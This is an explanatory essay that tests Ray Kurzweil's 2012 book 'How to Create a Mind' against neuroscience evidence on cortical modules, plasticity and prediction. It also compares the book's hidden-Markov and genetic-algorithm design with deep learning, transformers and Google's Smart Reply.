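# Ray Kurzweil's "How to Create a Mind" (2012): its theory of the brain and its AI forecasts, tested against deep learning

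## What does the book say a mind is, and how would it build one?

*How to Create a Mind* is a book by the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil about how the human brain thinks and how engineers could build a machine that thinks the same way. It focuses on the neocortex, the thin, folded outer layer of the mammalian brain, which is central to perception, language and planning. Kurzweil argues that the neocortex does nearly all of its work with about 300 million copies of one fairly simple mechanism. He also argues that software copying this mechanism would match a human mind, and estimates that this will happen by 2029. Viking published the book on 13 November 2012, according to the *Book Summary* on its website.

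Kurzweil was an engineer who had invented a print-to-speech reading machine for the blind, founded the company that later became Nuance (a contributor to Apple's assistant Siri), and built commercial speech recognition systems in the 1980s and 1990s. Much of the book's machine design is a scaled-up version of those speech systems.

Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, read an early draft of the book. *Deep learning* (2013) recounts that when the two met in July 2012, Kurzweil wanted to start a company to build a computer that could understand language and draw inferences from it. Page replied that an independent company would find it very hard to get the data and computing power it needed, and suggested that Kurzweil join Google instead. On 14 December Kurzweil announced that he would join Google as a director of engineering, working on machine learning and language processing. Engadget's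 *Ray Kurzweil becomes a Googler, named Director of Engineering* (2012) gave his start date as 17 December, five weeks after the book came out.

### One mechanism, 300 million copies

Kurzweil starts from the claim that only mammals can represent a pattern of several things with a single symbol and then use that symbol as an element of a larger pattern. By repeating this step, humans build words from letters, sentences from words, and eventually ideas. He calls his account of how the neocortex does this the pattern recognition theory of mind.

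Kurzweil thinks the brain can have billions of cells and still work by a simple method. He compares it to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate image produced by repeating the formula Z = Z² + C. He even says that a single neuron is more complex than the overall structure of the neocortex.

Kurzweil bases some of his argument on thought experiments. Most people recite the alphabet easily but stumble when they try it backwards, and he concludes that memory holds patterns as ordered lists that run in one direction. He also asks the reader to picture someone they have met only once or twice. The picture is usually poor, and he infers that the brain stores only sequences of features, not images or recordings. He turns to anatomy for evidence about neurons, which neither exercise provides.

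The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle had proposed that the neocortex consists of similar columns of cells running through its depth. Kurzweil estimated that there are about 500,000 columns with 60,000 neurons each, or 30 billion neurons in total. At about 100 neurons per pattern recognizer, that makes 300 million recognizers, according to *Kurzweil's Pattern-Recognition Theory of Mind* (Wadhawan, 2014), part of a blog series that follows the book closely. Each column contains about 600 recognizers, interwoven with no physical boundaries between them.

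Every recognizer runs the same procedure, whether it handles a joke or the edge of a shape. In an interview with O'Keefe, *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (2013), Kurzweil acknowledged that this departs from much of neuroscience, which assigns different procedures to different regions. Critics of the book have raised this as an objection.

A recognizer has inputs, an output and a threshold. Its inputs are dendrites, the branches through which neurons receive signals, and each one leads back to recognizers for some smaller pattern. Its output is an axon, the fibre through which neurons send signals, and it connects to every larger pattern of which this one is a part. In reading, recognizers for strokes feed recognizers for letters, and those feed recognizers for words. The recognizer for A needs no separate copy for each word that contains an A, since its axon branches to all of them.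 (The theory still allows for a great many copies. Kurzweil thinks the brain stores a loved one's face thousands of times, in different lights and with different expressions.)

Wadhawan (2014) quotes the book's description of the rest of the mechanism. For each input, the recognizer stores three parameters: how important the input is, how large it should be, and how much that size varies. In speech, size means duration, so a drawn-out vowel can still count as the same vowel. The recognizer uses these parameters and the incoming signals to compute the probability that its pattern is present. It can fire even if some inputs are missing. Inhibitory signals from lower or higher levels make it less likely to fire when something else present is inconsistent with its pattern.

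### A smudged letter

Signals also run downwards. In the book's example, once a reader has read A, P, P and L, the APPLE recognizer sends a signal down to the E recognizer, which lowers its threshold so that a badly printed E will set it off.

Made-up numbers show how much difference the top-down signal can make. Suppose the last letter is so smudged that its shape alone suggests C with a probability of 0.6 and E with a probability of 0.4. The word level, having registered APPL, gives E a probability of 0.9 and C only 0.01. (The remaining 0.09 goes to letters that the shape rules out, such as the Y of APPLY.) Multiply the two figures for each letter, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

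| Letter | From the shape | From the word | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.360 | 0.98 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.02 |

Although the shape favoured C, context leads the system to read E with near certainty. But clear print can outweigh context. If the shape gave C a probability of 0.999 and E 0.001, the same calculation would put C at about 0.92, and the system would register a misprint.

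Kurzweil applies this account to much more than reading. Recalling a memory, he says, means activating the same lists without the original stimulus. In dreams and idle thought, patterns trigger one another in no logical order, while in deliberate problem-solving a person steers the process. He places recognizers for qualities such as irony, beauty and humor high in the hierarchy.

None of the hierarchy exists at birth. The embryo grows many spare connections, and recognizers connect to them as experience supplies patterns. When no recognizer matches a pattern, the neocortex stores it as a new one and links it to the smaller patterns that make it up, so learning and recognition happen together from the start. Kurzweil told O'Keefe that adults have filled their neocortex and must forget things to make room for new ones.

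### From speech recognition to a digital mind

The mathematics that Kurzweil proposes for all this comes from speech recognition. A hidden Markov model is a statistical model that infers a sequence of unseen states, such as words, from noisy observations, such as sounds. It holds one set of probabilities for which state follows which, and another for what each state tends to produce. To score a possible sequence of states, the program multiplies the probabilities along it:

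P(states, sounds) = ∏ P(stateₜ | stateₜ₋₁) × P(soundₜ | stateₜ)

The program then picks the sequence with the highest score. It calculates each score with the same kind of multiplication as in the APPLE example, but over a whole utterance.

*Palmistry*, a review of an earlier book on the neocortex, pointed out that plain hidden Markov models fail on long-distance dependencies in language, such as the agreement between a subject and a verb several words later. A hierarchical hidden Markov model, whose states are themselves smaller hidden Markov models, does somewhat better because the state for a whole phrase can persist while the states for its words change. Kurzweil holds that the neocortex does something mathematically very close to this.

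Such a model needs many settings before it can learn, including the initial layout of the hierarchy and the threshold at each level. Kurzweil calls them "God parameters". In his speech recognition work, he chose them with a genetic algorithm. The program tested complete sets of settings, kept the ones that gave the best recognition, and combined and altered those to make the next set of candidates, repeating this over many generations. *How to create a mind 7* (2012), a reader's notes on the relevant chapter, mentions that the search found unexpected improvements.

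His digital mind would be a hierarchical hidden Markov model tuned in the same way, but it would also have to build its own hierarchy, which is a large addition. Kurzweil conceded that the field had not managed this, since most such models had fairly fixed connections. Du Castel (2015), in *Pattern activation/recognition theory of mind*, notes that Kurzweil would use linear programming for this self-organization, a standard technique for finding the best use of limited resources. The resource here is recognizers. Extra copies of a common pattern make recognition more robust but use up memory.

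Even a perfect copy of the neocortex would be useless without an education, which the book plans to provide mostly through reading. According to *How to Make a Mind* (2013), an excerpt that Kurzweil published in *The Futurist*, the builders would start with networks that other people had already trained to recognize speech, printed characters and the structures of language. The system would then read documents from the web, mastering roughly one conceptual level at a time and rereading the same documents to learn the next, much as people get more from a book when they reread it. Every other machine could immediately copy what one machine learned.

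Kurzweil would also add parts that the brain lacks, including a critical-thinking module that would constantly check the system's patterns against one another in the background for contradictions. When it found a contradiction, it would search its own memory and the available literature, and either discard one of the conflicting ideas or look for a higher-level idea that explains both. Kurzweil says people hold inconsistent beliefs so comfortably because they have no such module.

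Another module would keep a list of open questions in every discipline and look for answers in unrelated ones. For example, Kurzweil uses physics to address a biology question, how an undirected process like evolution could produce ever more complex creatures. Gas molecules also move at random, yet given time virtually all of them leave an open beaker. He would let the system work through many lists of constraints at once, whereas he thinks people manage about four, and give it precise databases and algorithms to consult. The system would also need a goal, and he suggests passing the Turing test, in which judges conversing by text try to tell a machine from a human, or, more ambitiously, contributing to a better world.

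These additions fit the theory a little awkwardly. Du Castel, who is sympathetic to the book, observed that the theory appeals because one mechanism does everything, yet the two modules and the linear programming are separate from that mechanism.

### Watson as evidence

The book relies heavily on the example of Watson, the IBM computer that beat two former champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The quiz's clues are full of puns and metaphors, and Watson got its knowledge from hundreds of millions of pages of ordinary text, including Wikipedia. Kurzweil saw Watson as proof that a machine could gain knowledge by reading.

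Some observers objected that Watson was only doing statistics and understood nothing. Kurzweil answered that the neocortex uses very similar mathematics, so anyone who says Watson lacks understanding for that reason must say the same of people. If the neocortex turns out to work differently, Watson may still understand language, but Kurzweil's comparison would not show that it does.

By Kurzweil's account, Watson read somewhat less well than an educated person and won because it combined that skill with perfect recall of an enormous library. A suitably modified Watson could report what critics had written about the main themes of *A Tale of Two Cities*, but it could not work the themes out from the novel. Kurzweil did not present Watson as an example of his own design. He described it as a collection of hundreds of interacting subsystems, and the book's introduction claims only a mathematical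 resemblance. Wadhawan, however, took Watson to be a successful artificial brain built on the pattern recognition theory.

Kurzweil also admired Wolfram|Alpha, a system of nearly the opposite kind, which computes answers to factual questions from data that its staff have checked by hand. Its creator, Stephen Wolfram, told him that it was right about 90% of the time, compared with about 80% for self-organizing methods like Watson's. Kurzweil wanted to combine both approaches in one machine. He argued that language is too ambiguous for hand-written rules, but that such rules work best for arithmetic and reference data.

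### The methods he passed over

A neural network consists of layers of simple numerical units joined by weights, and a "deep" network has many layers. Each unit adds its weighted inputs and passes on a result, and training changes the weights. Kurzweil knew the idea well. Twenty years before *How to Create a Mind*, he had explained to general readers in *Another Formula for Intelligence* (Kurzweil, 1992) how a neuron sums thousands of incoming messages and then either fires or does not.

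In 2012 Kurzweil was nonetheless unimpressed with neural networks. The book traces them back to the 1950s, and according to Shortform's *The History of Neural Networks*, the early ones learned basic patterns but failed on real-world complexity and lost their funding. By contrast, hidden Markov models, genetic algorithms and vector quantization (a way of compressing sound into a limited set of typical samples) had all worked in products Kurzweil sold. His theory also has a larger basic unit of learning, a module of about 100 neurons that already comes with a threshold and stored expectations about the size and importance of each input. In a neural network, learning happens at the connections between single units modelled loosely on neurons.

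Kurzweil's design most closely resembled hierarchical temporal memory, a theory of the neocortex from Jeff Hawkins, the entrepreneur behind the Palm handheld computer. The resemblance led the psychologist Gary Marcus to doubt the book's claim to novelty in his review, *Ray Kurzweil’s Dubious New Theory of Mind* (2012). *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits* (George and Hawkins, 2009) describes a tree of nodes that all run the same learning procedure. Each node stores patterns and the order in which they tend to occur. It passes its degree of certainty up to its parent, receives the parent's in return, and combines the two by the rules of probability, as in the APPLE example. Higher nodes cover more space and longer stretches of time.

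Kurzweil acknowledged the similarity but thought his version was better at detecting patterns. His recognizers store explicit parameters for size and importance, and he used a genetic algorithm to tune the whole system. George and Hawkins went further into the biology, matching their equations to particular layers and circuits of the cortex and deriving testable predictions.

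## Does the neocortex work the way the book says?

*How to Create a Mind* makes claims about anatomy and brain activity that experiments can check, although its example of reciting the alphabet backwards may prove very little. The technology writer Simson Garfinkel was therefore too harsh when he objected, in his *Washington Post* review, that the pattern recognition theory of mind is not a theory because nobody can test it. Garfinkel himself went on to write that the next three decades would show who was right.

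Kurzweil claimed that the neocortex consists of near-identical modules and that one region can take over another's work. He also claimed that it processes information hierarchically, with predictions flowing downwards, and that this mechanism accounts for nearly all thought. The evidence is good for hierarchy, mixed for interchangeable regions, and poor for identical modules.

### Modules of 100 neurons

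Kurzweil's figure of 300 million recognizers assumes that the neocortex has 30 billion neurons, which is probably too high. In *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain an isometrically scaled-up primate brain*, Azevedo and colleagues (2009) dissolved brain tissue and counted the cell nuclei. They found about 16 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, which would make 160 million recognizers at 100 neurons per module. The theory could still hold with fewer recognizers, but only if the modules exist.

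His main evidence for these modules came from the neuroscientist Henry Markram's laboratory. Perin, Berger and Markram recorded from up to 12 neurons at a time in slices of rat cortex for *A synaptic organizing principle for cortical neuronal groups* (2011). Two neurons were more likely to connect if they were both connected to many of the same neurons. The researchers inferred from this rule that the cells form groups of a few dozen, with several groups interlaced in the same space. The pattern was similar in different animals, so they concluded that it did not depend on individual experience. They speculated that the groups were Lego-like building blocks of perception, a comparison Markram and Perin also used in the title of *Innate neural assemblies for lego memory* (2011). Prospect's *Delusions of a “besotted technophile”* (2013), a hostile review of the book, traced Kurzweil's 100-neuron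 modules to this work.

The rat study supports clustering, but Kurzweil's theory needs much more than that. The study covered one cell type in one region, and the groups it found were smaller than the ones he proposed. The researchers did not test whether a group learns a pattern or signals to a larger group when that pattern appears.

Kurzweil also relied on a study of the brain's long-distance wiring, *The Geometric Structure of the Brain Fiber Pathways* (Wedeen and colleagues, 2012). The study used a form of MRI that tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, and reported that in humans and four other primate species the fibres cross at right angles, like the threads of a woven sheet. Kurzweil took this grid as a sign of a common algorithm. Catani and colleagues (2012) replied in *Comment on "The Geometric Structure of the Brain Fiber Pathways"* that their own measurements of fibre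 crossings across the whole brain did not support a grid, and that the pattern was most likely an artifact of the imaging method. Wedeen's team defended their finding. Even if they were right, the layout of the fibres would reveal little about what the tissue at each end computes.

Much better maps now exist. The MICrONS Consortium (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos. The team then imaged the same cubic millimetre of tissue with electron microscopes and reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses, the junctions between neurons. Ding and colleagues (2025) used the map in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* and found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect more often than their physical closeness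 alone would explain, both within and between visual areas.

Kurzweil hoped for this kind of general wiring rule. But the rule can hold throughout the cortex even if the cortex isn't divided into units of 100 neurons, and the map has not revealed such units. It does show a good deal of specialization. Schneider-Mizell and colleagues (2025), in *Inhibitory specificity from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex*, found that inhibitory neurons connect selectively to particular types of cell.

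Human tissue shows a similar mix of shared parts and local differences. *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization* (Jorstad and colleagues, 2023) compared gene activity in eight cortical areas. All eight had the same 24 broad classes of cell, but in different proportions, and the primary visual cortex had some specialized inhibitory neurons.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch had made much the same complaint when he reviewed the book for *Science* in February 2013. In a passage that Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year* reprinted, he wrote that brains are made of hundreds of distinct cell types, not "billions of identical LEGO blocks", and that scientists barely understand their elaborate wiring rules. He also pointed out that Kurzweil had mistaken the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, for cortex, and apical dendrites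 for axons. The second error matters to the theory because the apical dendrites of many cortical neurons receive much of the feedback from other areas, and Kurzweil's top-down signals are this kind of feedback.

The best reply to Koch is that an algorithm can be simple even when the cells running it are not. Kurzweil was describing what the tissue computes, and different cell types might all contribute to one computation. *Brain Building?* (McCray, 2013) recounts that Koch, who praised Kurzweil's command of artificial intelligence, placed people who study the brain on a spectrum from those who want to account for every ion channel to those who want only the algorithm, with Kurzweil near the algorithm end. But a defender who argues that the details of cells and wiring do not matter cannot also use them as evidence for the theory.

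### Can one region do another's work?

Kurzweil also argued from function. In McGinn's summary, one part of the neocortex can take over from another because all parts work on the same principles (*Mind Out*, an extract from McGinn's review reprinted by Berfrois).

His example was the visual cortex of people born blind, which responds to language. The main study is Bedny and colleagues' *Language processing in the occipital cortex of congenitally blind adults*. The occipital cortex, at the back of the head, contains the main visual areas. The researchers measured blood oxygen, which rises with neural activity, while blind volunteers listened to speech. The left visual cortex responded more to sentences than to degraded speech that was harder to process, so effort alone could not explain the response. It also responded to the sounds of words, their meanings and how they combined into sentences,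 as the usual language areas do.

Bownds (2011), in *Language processing in our visual brain*, quotes the study's conclusion that a brain region can come to process language without "innate microcircuit properties" suited to it. That is close to the conclusion Kurzweil wanted. Later work extended the finding to mathematics. *Evidence from blindness for a cognitively pluripotent cortex* describes visual areas in blind people that respond to the difficulty of equations.

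Disrupting a brain region can test whether it contributes to a task, which activity alone does not prove. In *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the occipital pole interferes with verbal processing in blind subjects* (2004), Amedi and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the back of the head while volunteers thought of verbs to go with nouns. Blind volunteers made more errors, but sighted ones did not. The visual cortex of blind people therefore seems to contribute to language processing.

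But the change seems to happen only early in life. MIT's *Young brains can take new functions* describes a study of 19 blind children aged 4 to 17. Their visual cortex responded to language similarly at every age, even in children who had not yet learned Braille. This suggests that the change is complete before the age of four, and that it doesn't depend on learning Braille, as researchers had suspected it might. Earlier work by two of the same researchers found the change only in people blind from birth.

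If adult brains are full, as Kurzweil believed, a person who goes blind at 30 would have little free space in the visual cortex. But the theory does not explain why flexibility disappears so early in childhood.

Makin and Krakauer (2023) doubt that such takeovers happen at all. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, they re-examine ten well-known cases, including studies of blindness, deafness, amputation and stroke, and argue that the brain strengthens or adjusts a region's existing inputs and abilities rather than giving it a fundamentally new function. Visual areas in sighted people also respond weakly to some sounds and touches, so blindness may amplify an existing response.

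That argument is stronger for amputation and adult stroke than for language in people born blind. Sensitivity to grammar is very different from a faint response to sound, and even a latent sensitivity to grammar would show that visual cortex is more versatile than its name suggests. But Makin and Krakauer do undermine the idea that a healthy region can simply take over from a damaged one. Many adults who lose language areas to a stroke never fully recover their speech, although most of their neocortex is intact.

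Even if the visual cortex of blind people really does take over language work, that would not show that the whole neocortex runs a single algorithm. Garfinkel reported that many of Kurzweil's detractors found this too big a jump and expected the brain to have many more algorithms. *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, the abstract of a scientific talk, describes an alternative in which the cortex is an array of reconfigurable blocks. If each block can perform several operations, a change of input could switch a visual area to language work even if the two jobs use different procedures. The blindness studies therefore fit this account as well as they fit Kurzweil's.

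According to the same abstract, nobody agrees on what the universal computation would be, and there is little evidence that uniform systems can handle language. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on text to predict what comes next, have since weakened the objection about language, because they use many repeated layers of one design. That makes a uniform cortex more plausible but does not show that the cortex is uniform.

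Blindness also raises a problem for the idea that the mind builds its concepts up from sensory patterns. *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* (2024), a review, concludes that blindness profoundly changes the visual system but leaves concepts largely unchanged. Kurzweil could answer that blind people reach the same high-level patterns through hearing, touch and conversation, but he would then have to explain why such different sensory input produces such similar concepts.

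### Hierarchy and prediction

Kurzweil had better evidence for describing the cortex as a hierarchy with signals running both ways. *Distributed Hierarchical Processing in the Primate Cerebral Cortex* (Felleman and Van Essen, 1991) lists 305 connections among 32 visual areas of the macaque monkey. Most of the connections run in both directions, and the areas can be ordered into levels. Many connections skip levels, so the ordering is looser than Kurzweil's hierarchy of strokes, letters and words.

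Everyday experience also suggests that the brain makes predictions. In Microsoft Research's *Will machines ever be intelligent?* (2026), the computer architect Doug Burger recalls an example from a book by Jeff Hawkins. Someone repairs an uneven basement step, forgets about it, and stumbles on the way down because the stairs no longer match what they expect. After a few trips, the new height feels normal. Subutai Ahmad, of Hawkins's company Numenta, responds that the brain constantly models its surroundings in fine detail without our noticing.

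Researchers can look for such predictions more directly with brain imaging. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain listening to speech*, Caucheteux and colleagues (2023) analysed scans of 304 people who listened to short stories. They ran the same stories through GPT-2, an early large language model, and recorded its internal values at each word. They fitted a simple formula to estimate activity in each part of the brain from those values, and tested it on scans they had held back.

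The formula worked better when the researchers added GPT-2's representation of words the listener had not yet heard. The improvement was greatest at about eight words ahead. Frontal and parietal areas, which are higher in the hierarchy, matched representations that were more abstract and looked further ahead than those matched by temporal areas, which are closer to the first stages of hearing. This is roughly what we would expect from Kurzweil's theory.

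A match between a model's numbers and brain activity shows only that the numbers contain information that also varies with brain activity. It does not show that the brain computes that information in the same way, or even that it is predicting. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, point out that models trained for prediction also learn features useful for many other language tasks. Those general features could explain the match whether or not the brain is predicting.

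Prediction of upcoming words is also hard to detect because speech is so regular. The words "once upon a" already contain plenty of information about the next word, so a brain recording can seem to show prediction when it only reflects what the listener has heard. Schönmann and colleagues (2025) tested a related method in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding during natural listening*. They found the supposed signs of prediction even in the sound of the speech itself, which cannot predict anything. Studies of this type therefore need stricter controls, though the result does not rule out prediction in the brain.

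None of this favours Kurzweil's hierarchical hidden Markov models either. GPT-2 is not one, and many different systems could produce numbers that correlate with the same scans.

The better-established ideas in this part of the theory are less original to Kurzweil. Gary Marcus argued in his review that the theory, besides resembling Hawkins's work, was in the spirit of the neocognitron, which the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima introduced in 1980. This was a layered network for recognizing characters. Cells in one layer detected small features, cells in the next tolerated shifts in the features' positions, and repeating the two steps produced detectors for whole characters.

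The original neocognitron passed signals only upwards, so it had nothing like the signal that the APPLE recognizer sends down to the E recognizer. But the idea of downward signals was almost as old. *An interactive activation model of context effects in letter perception* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1981) described a model with levels for features, letters and words, in which active words strengthened their letters. The model was meant to explain the known experimental result that people identify a briefly shown letter more accurately inside a word than on its own.

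Marcus also had his own reasons to distrust a single mechanism, as he saw the mind as a "kluge", a clumsy assembly of parts (Danaylov, 2012, *Gary Marcus on AI*). In Kurzweil's defence, an old idea can still be correct. His contribution was to combine existing ideas and extend them to the whole of thought. Dileep George, Hawkins's co-author, praised this ability to synthesize ideas in an endorsement on the book's website (*About The Author*). The neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio also endorsed the book there, but he described how the brain generates intelligence as a problem that people would begin to solve in the future.

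### Is recognition all of thought?

The theory has least support where Kurzweil extends it to nearly all thought. Koch objected to his claim that only mammals can think hierarchically. In a passage quoted in Vice's *Here's Your Ray Kurzweil Grain of Salt*, Koch complained that the book denied higher mental abilities to birds, insects, and octopuses and their relatives. He added that Kurzweil underrated the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help select actions and learn from rewards.

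Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, trained two crows, which have no neocortex, to peck at brackets in nested order, with one pair inside another. The crows could then do the same with brackets they had not trained on, about as well as children in an earlier experiment. Nested brackets are far simpler than human ideas, and some researchers suspect that animals solve such tasks by learning the order of items. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that hierarchical thinking requires a neocortex.

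The philosopher Colin McGinn criticized the extension on different grounds in *The New York Review of Books*. He argued that recognizing patterns belongs to perception, which sorts what reaches the senses and is only part of the mind. Pain, moods, intentions and talking silently to oneself are not obviously cases of recognizing anything. McCray quotes McGinn's charge that Kurzweil "makes no serious effort to generalize beyond the perceptual case".

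Kurzweil extends his account to recall, dreams and problem-solving, so his recognizers generate thoughts as well as recognize patterns. The account works best for remembering a sequence, such as a song. It explains much less about why a person forms an intention or feels pain, because calling these patterns doesn't explain how the brain produces them.

McGinn also objected to the word "recognizer". He thought that only a conscious subject can recognize something, and that saying neurons do it means imagining little people inside the head. Joe Herbert, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, disagreed in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that assemblies of neurons do recognize and understand, and that the brain generates the mind "as wings enable flight". McGinn replied that wings enable a bird to fly but don't fly themselves, and that neurons likewise enable a person to think without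 thinking themselves.

This objection leaves most of Kurzweil's mechanism intact. An engineer can replace "recognizes an E" with "fires when enough of the inputs associated with an E are active", and the calculation stays the same. But the new wording removes the impression that describing the firing explains understanding. Kurzweil would still need an argument for how 300 million such devices produce a person who knows what an apple is.

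## Was the AI that succeeded built the way the book advised?

The book came out just as AI research was turning towards the method that had left Kurzweil unimpressed. In autumn 2012 a deep neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. Two doctoral students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, had designed it with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. AlexNet's five best guesses left out the right label for 15% of the test images, compared with 26% for the runner-up. "They did much better than the existing technology," Hinton recalled in WNYC Studios' *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. Eleven days after the book's publication, Markoff (2012) reported a run of such results in the New York Times article *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of handwriting recognition, told him that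 a jump in accuracy of this size was "very rare indeed".

Speech recognition, Kurzweil's own field, was changing too. A typical system used a hidden Markov model to track the order of the sounds and a separate acoustic model to judge which sound each slice of audio resembled. Researchers replaced the acoustic model with a deep network but at first kept the Markov model. An utterance can be any length, and deep networks of that period needed inputs of a fixed size, according to the online commentary *Intelligence is not Artificial*. The first speech products to use deep learning appeared in 2012, according to Scientific American's *Springtime for AI*. So when Kurzweil's book came out that year, the best systems still used part of the technique he recommended. Within a few years, engineers had networks that could also handle the order of the sounds, and they dropped the Markov model.

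### Gradient descent instead of genetic algorithms

A new network usually starts with random weights, so its first answers are useless. Gradient descent measures the error on some examples, works out how the error would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit of weight)

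Suppose a network has a single weight of 0.5. It multiplies an input of 2 by this weight and outputs 1, but the right answer is 3, so the squared error is 4. At this point, raising the weight reduces the error at a rate of 8 per unit of weight. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.4 to 0.9. The output becomes 1.8 and the squared error drops to 1.44.

Real networks have millions or billions of weights. Backpropagation calculates how the error changes with each weight in a single sweep from the output back to the input, using roughly twice the computation needed to run the network once. Each trial of a genetic algorithm provides much less information, because it measures only how well a complete set of values performed, not which values helped. That is enough to tune the thresholds and layout of a speech recognizer, as Kurzweil did, but not to set a billion weights.

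Backpropagation had its own difficulty with deep networks, because the training signal could shrink at each layer on its way back. If each of 20 layers halves the signal, only about a millionth of it reaches the first layer. In *Ray Kurzweil: Future of Intelligence*, an MIT lecture he gave about five years after joining Google, Kurzweil said the solution was fairly straightforward mathematics and had made hundred-layer networks possible.

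Evolutionary search is still sometimes used to choose a network's layout, which is close to what Kurzweil had in mind. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) used it to find a design that matched a large translation network with 38% fewer weights. But designers mostly choose layouts by experiment and judgement, and the networks learn by gradient descent.

### The transformer instead of the Markov model

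A hidden Markov model carries information forward only through its current state. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading network for language in the mid-2010s, carries much more but still works through a text one word at a time. In June 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*, by Vaswani and colleagues at Google, introduced the transformer, which lets each position in a text draw directly on other positions.

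The words "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", not "is". At the last position, the network computes a list of numbers called a query. Each of the five positions has another list, called a key. The network multiplies the query and each key entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score. If the scores are 3 for "keys", 1 for "cabinet" and 0 for each of the other words, the network raises the constant e (about 2.718) to each score and divides by the total, which gives "keys" a share of 0.78, "cabinet" 0.11 and the rest 0.04 each. It then mixes information from the five positions in those proportions. Most of the mixture comes from the plural noun "keys", so "are" becomes the more likely next word.

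Training sets the weights that produce the queries and keys. Each layer compares queries with keys several times in parallel, then passes every position through a small neural network. A large language model stacks dozens of these layers. Kurzweil's design would rely on its state for the whole phrase instead of these comparisons.

### What else carried over

| The book's design | Large language models | Match |
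|---|---|---|
| Knowledge learned from data | Same | Close |
| Education by reading | Same, with a different curriculum | Close |
| Layers of abstraction | Many layers, but each covers the whole text | Loose |
| Hidden Markov models | Transformer | Replaced |
| Top-down signals | Context from other positions | Loose |
| Tuning by genetic algorithm | Gradient descent, plus designers' choices | Replaced |
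| Module for contradictions | Some checking while answering | Loose |

Kurzweil's best advice was to have the AI read, although he expected it to learn one level at a time. Deep learning once worked somewhat like this. In 2006 Hinton found a more efficient way to train individual layers, starting with one that learned simple features such as edges, according to an article quoted in Isegoria's *Artificial intelligence is always right around the corner*. AlexNet's designers trained all the layers together, and developers of language models do the same.

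Rereading has also mattered less than Kurzweil expected. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reports that GPT-3 was trained on its Wikipedia text about 3.4 times, but on less than half of its largest collection of web pages.

Kurzweil underestimated how much a neural network could learn from text alone. In the MIT lecture, he gave the lack of labels as one reason big neural networks would struggle with language. He said there were billions of examples but nobody had annotated them, and any annotation would be more language that the machine could not understand. Large language models avoid this problem because the next word in a text serves as the label. During training, the model predicts the next word, compares its prediction with the actual word, and adjusts its weights.

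A transformer's layers match Kurzweil's hierarchy only loosely. Later layers tend to represent more abstract things than early ones, as in his design. But each higher level in his hierarchy covers a longer stretch of text, from letters to words to sentences, while every layer of a transformer can draw on all the text so far. He also wanted the hierarchy to build itself, whereas engineers fix the number of layers before training starts.

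A transformer has no direct counterpart to the signal that the APPLE recognizer sends down to the E recognizer. When the network processes a text, information moves from the first layer to the last. Context can still settle a doubtful letter, because each layer combines information about the letter with information about its neighbours. Error signals travel backwards during training, but they change the network's weights, not how it processes the current text. The closest thing to feedback occurs when the model generates text, because each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next.

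Kurzweil wanted an AI to check its ideas for contradictions constantly. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and sometimes catch their own mistakes, but only while working on a request. A language model also has no separate store of ideas to search for contradictions, because its knowledge is spread across its weights.

### Smart Reply, a trial of the hierarchy

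At Google, Kurzweil's team put a version of his hierarchy into Smart Reply, a product that offers three short answers to an incoming email. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the product's first version, which used an LSTM to read the message word by word and then score possible replies, also word by word, from a fixed set of common sentences. To save time, the program kept only the most promising openings as it scored. It assisted with 10% of the replies sent from the mobile version of Inbox, one of Google's email apps.

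*Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017) presented the replacement for the LSTM. Kurzweil is the last of its nine authors, and the paper cites *How to Create a Mind* and adopts the book's hierarchy of modules. But each module is a feed-forward neural network, in which signals run only from input to output, and the team trained them all by gradient descent. The team did take its reason for abandoning the LSTM from Kurzweil's theory. If the hierarchy handles relationships between distant elements, the modules don't have to, so they can be feed-forward networks, which are much faster.

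The system first breaks a text into n-grams, short runs of neighbouring words. Each n-gram has a learned list of 320 numbers, and the system adds these lists. This discards most of the word order, but in early experiments a second network could rebuild the original sentence from the sum with very little uncertainty about each word.

The hierarchy has two levels. At the first, separate networks process the body of the email and its subject line, and training pushes each to predict the reply without the other. At the second, another network combines their results into a single list of numbers for the email, hₓ. A parallel set of networks produces a list for each possible reply, h_y. The score for a pair is the dot product of the two, the same operation that compares queries with keys in a transformer:

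S(x, y) = hₓ · h_y

Since the possible replies never change, Google could calculate their lists in advance. A new email needs only one pass through the networks and a search for the highest-scoring replies.

The team collected about 300 million pairs of emails and replies, and kept 5% for testing. They trained the network to score each email's real reply above the replies to other emails in the same batch, so a bigger batch gave it more wrong replies to compare against. When they raised the batch size from 25 to 50, the network picked the real reply out of 100 candidates 52% of the time, up from 48%. A network that processed the email and reply together was right 49% of the time with batches of 25, but using it to score every reply took five times as long as the LSTM system.

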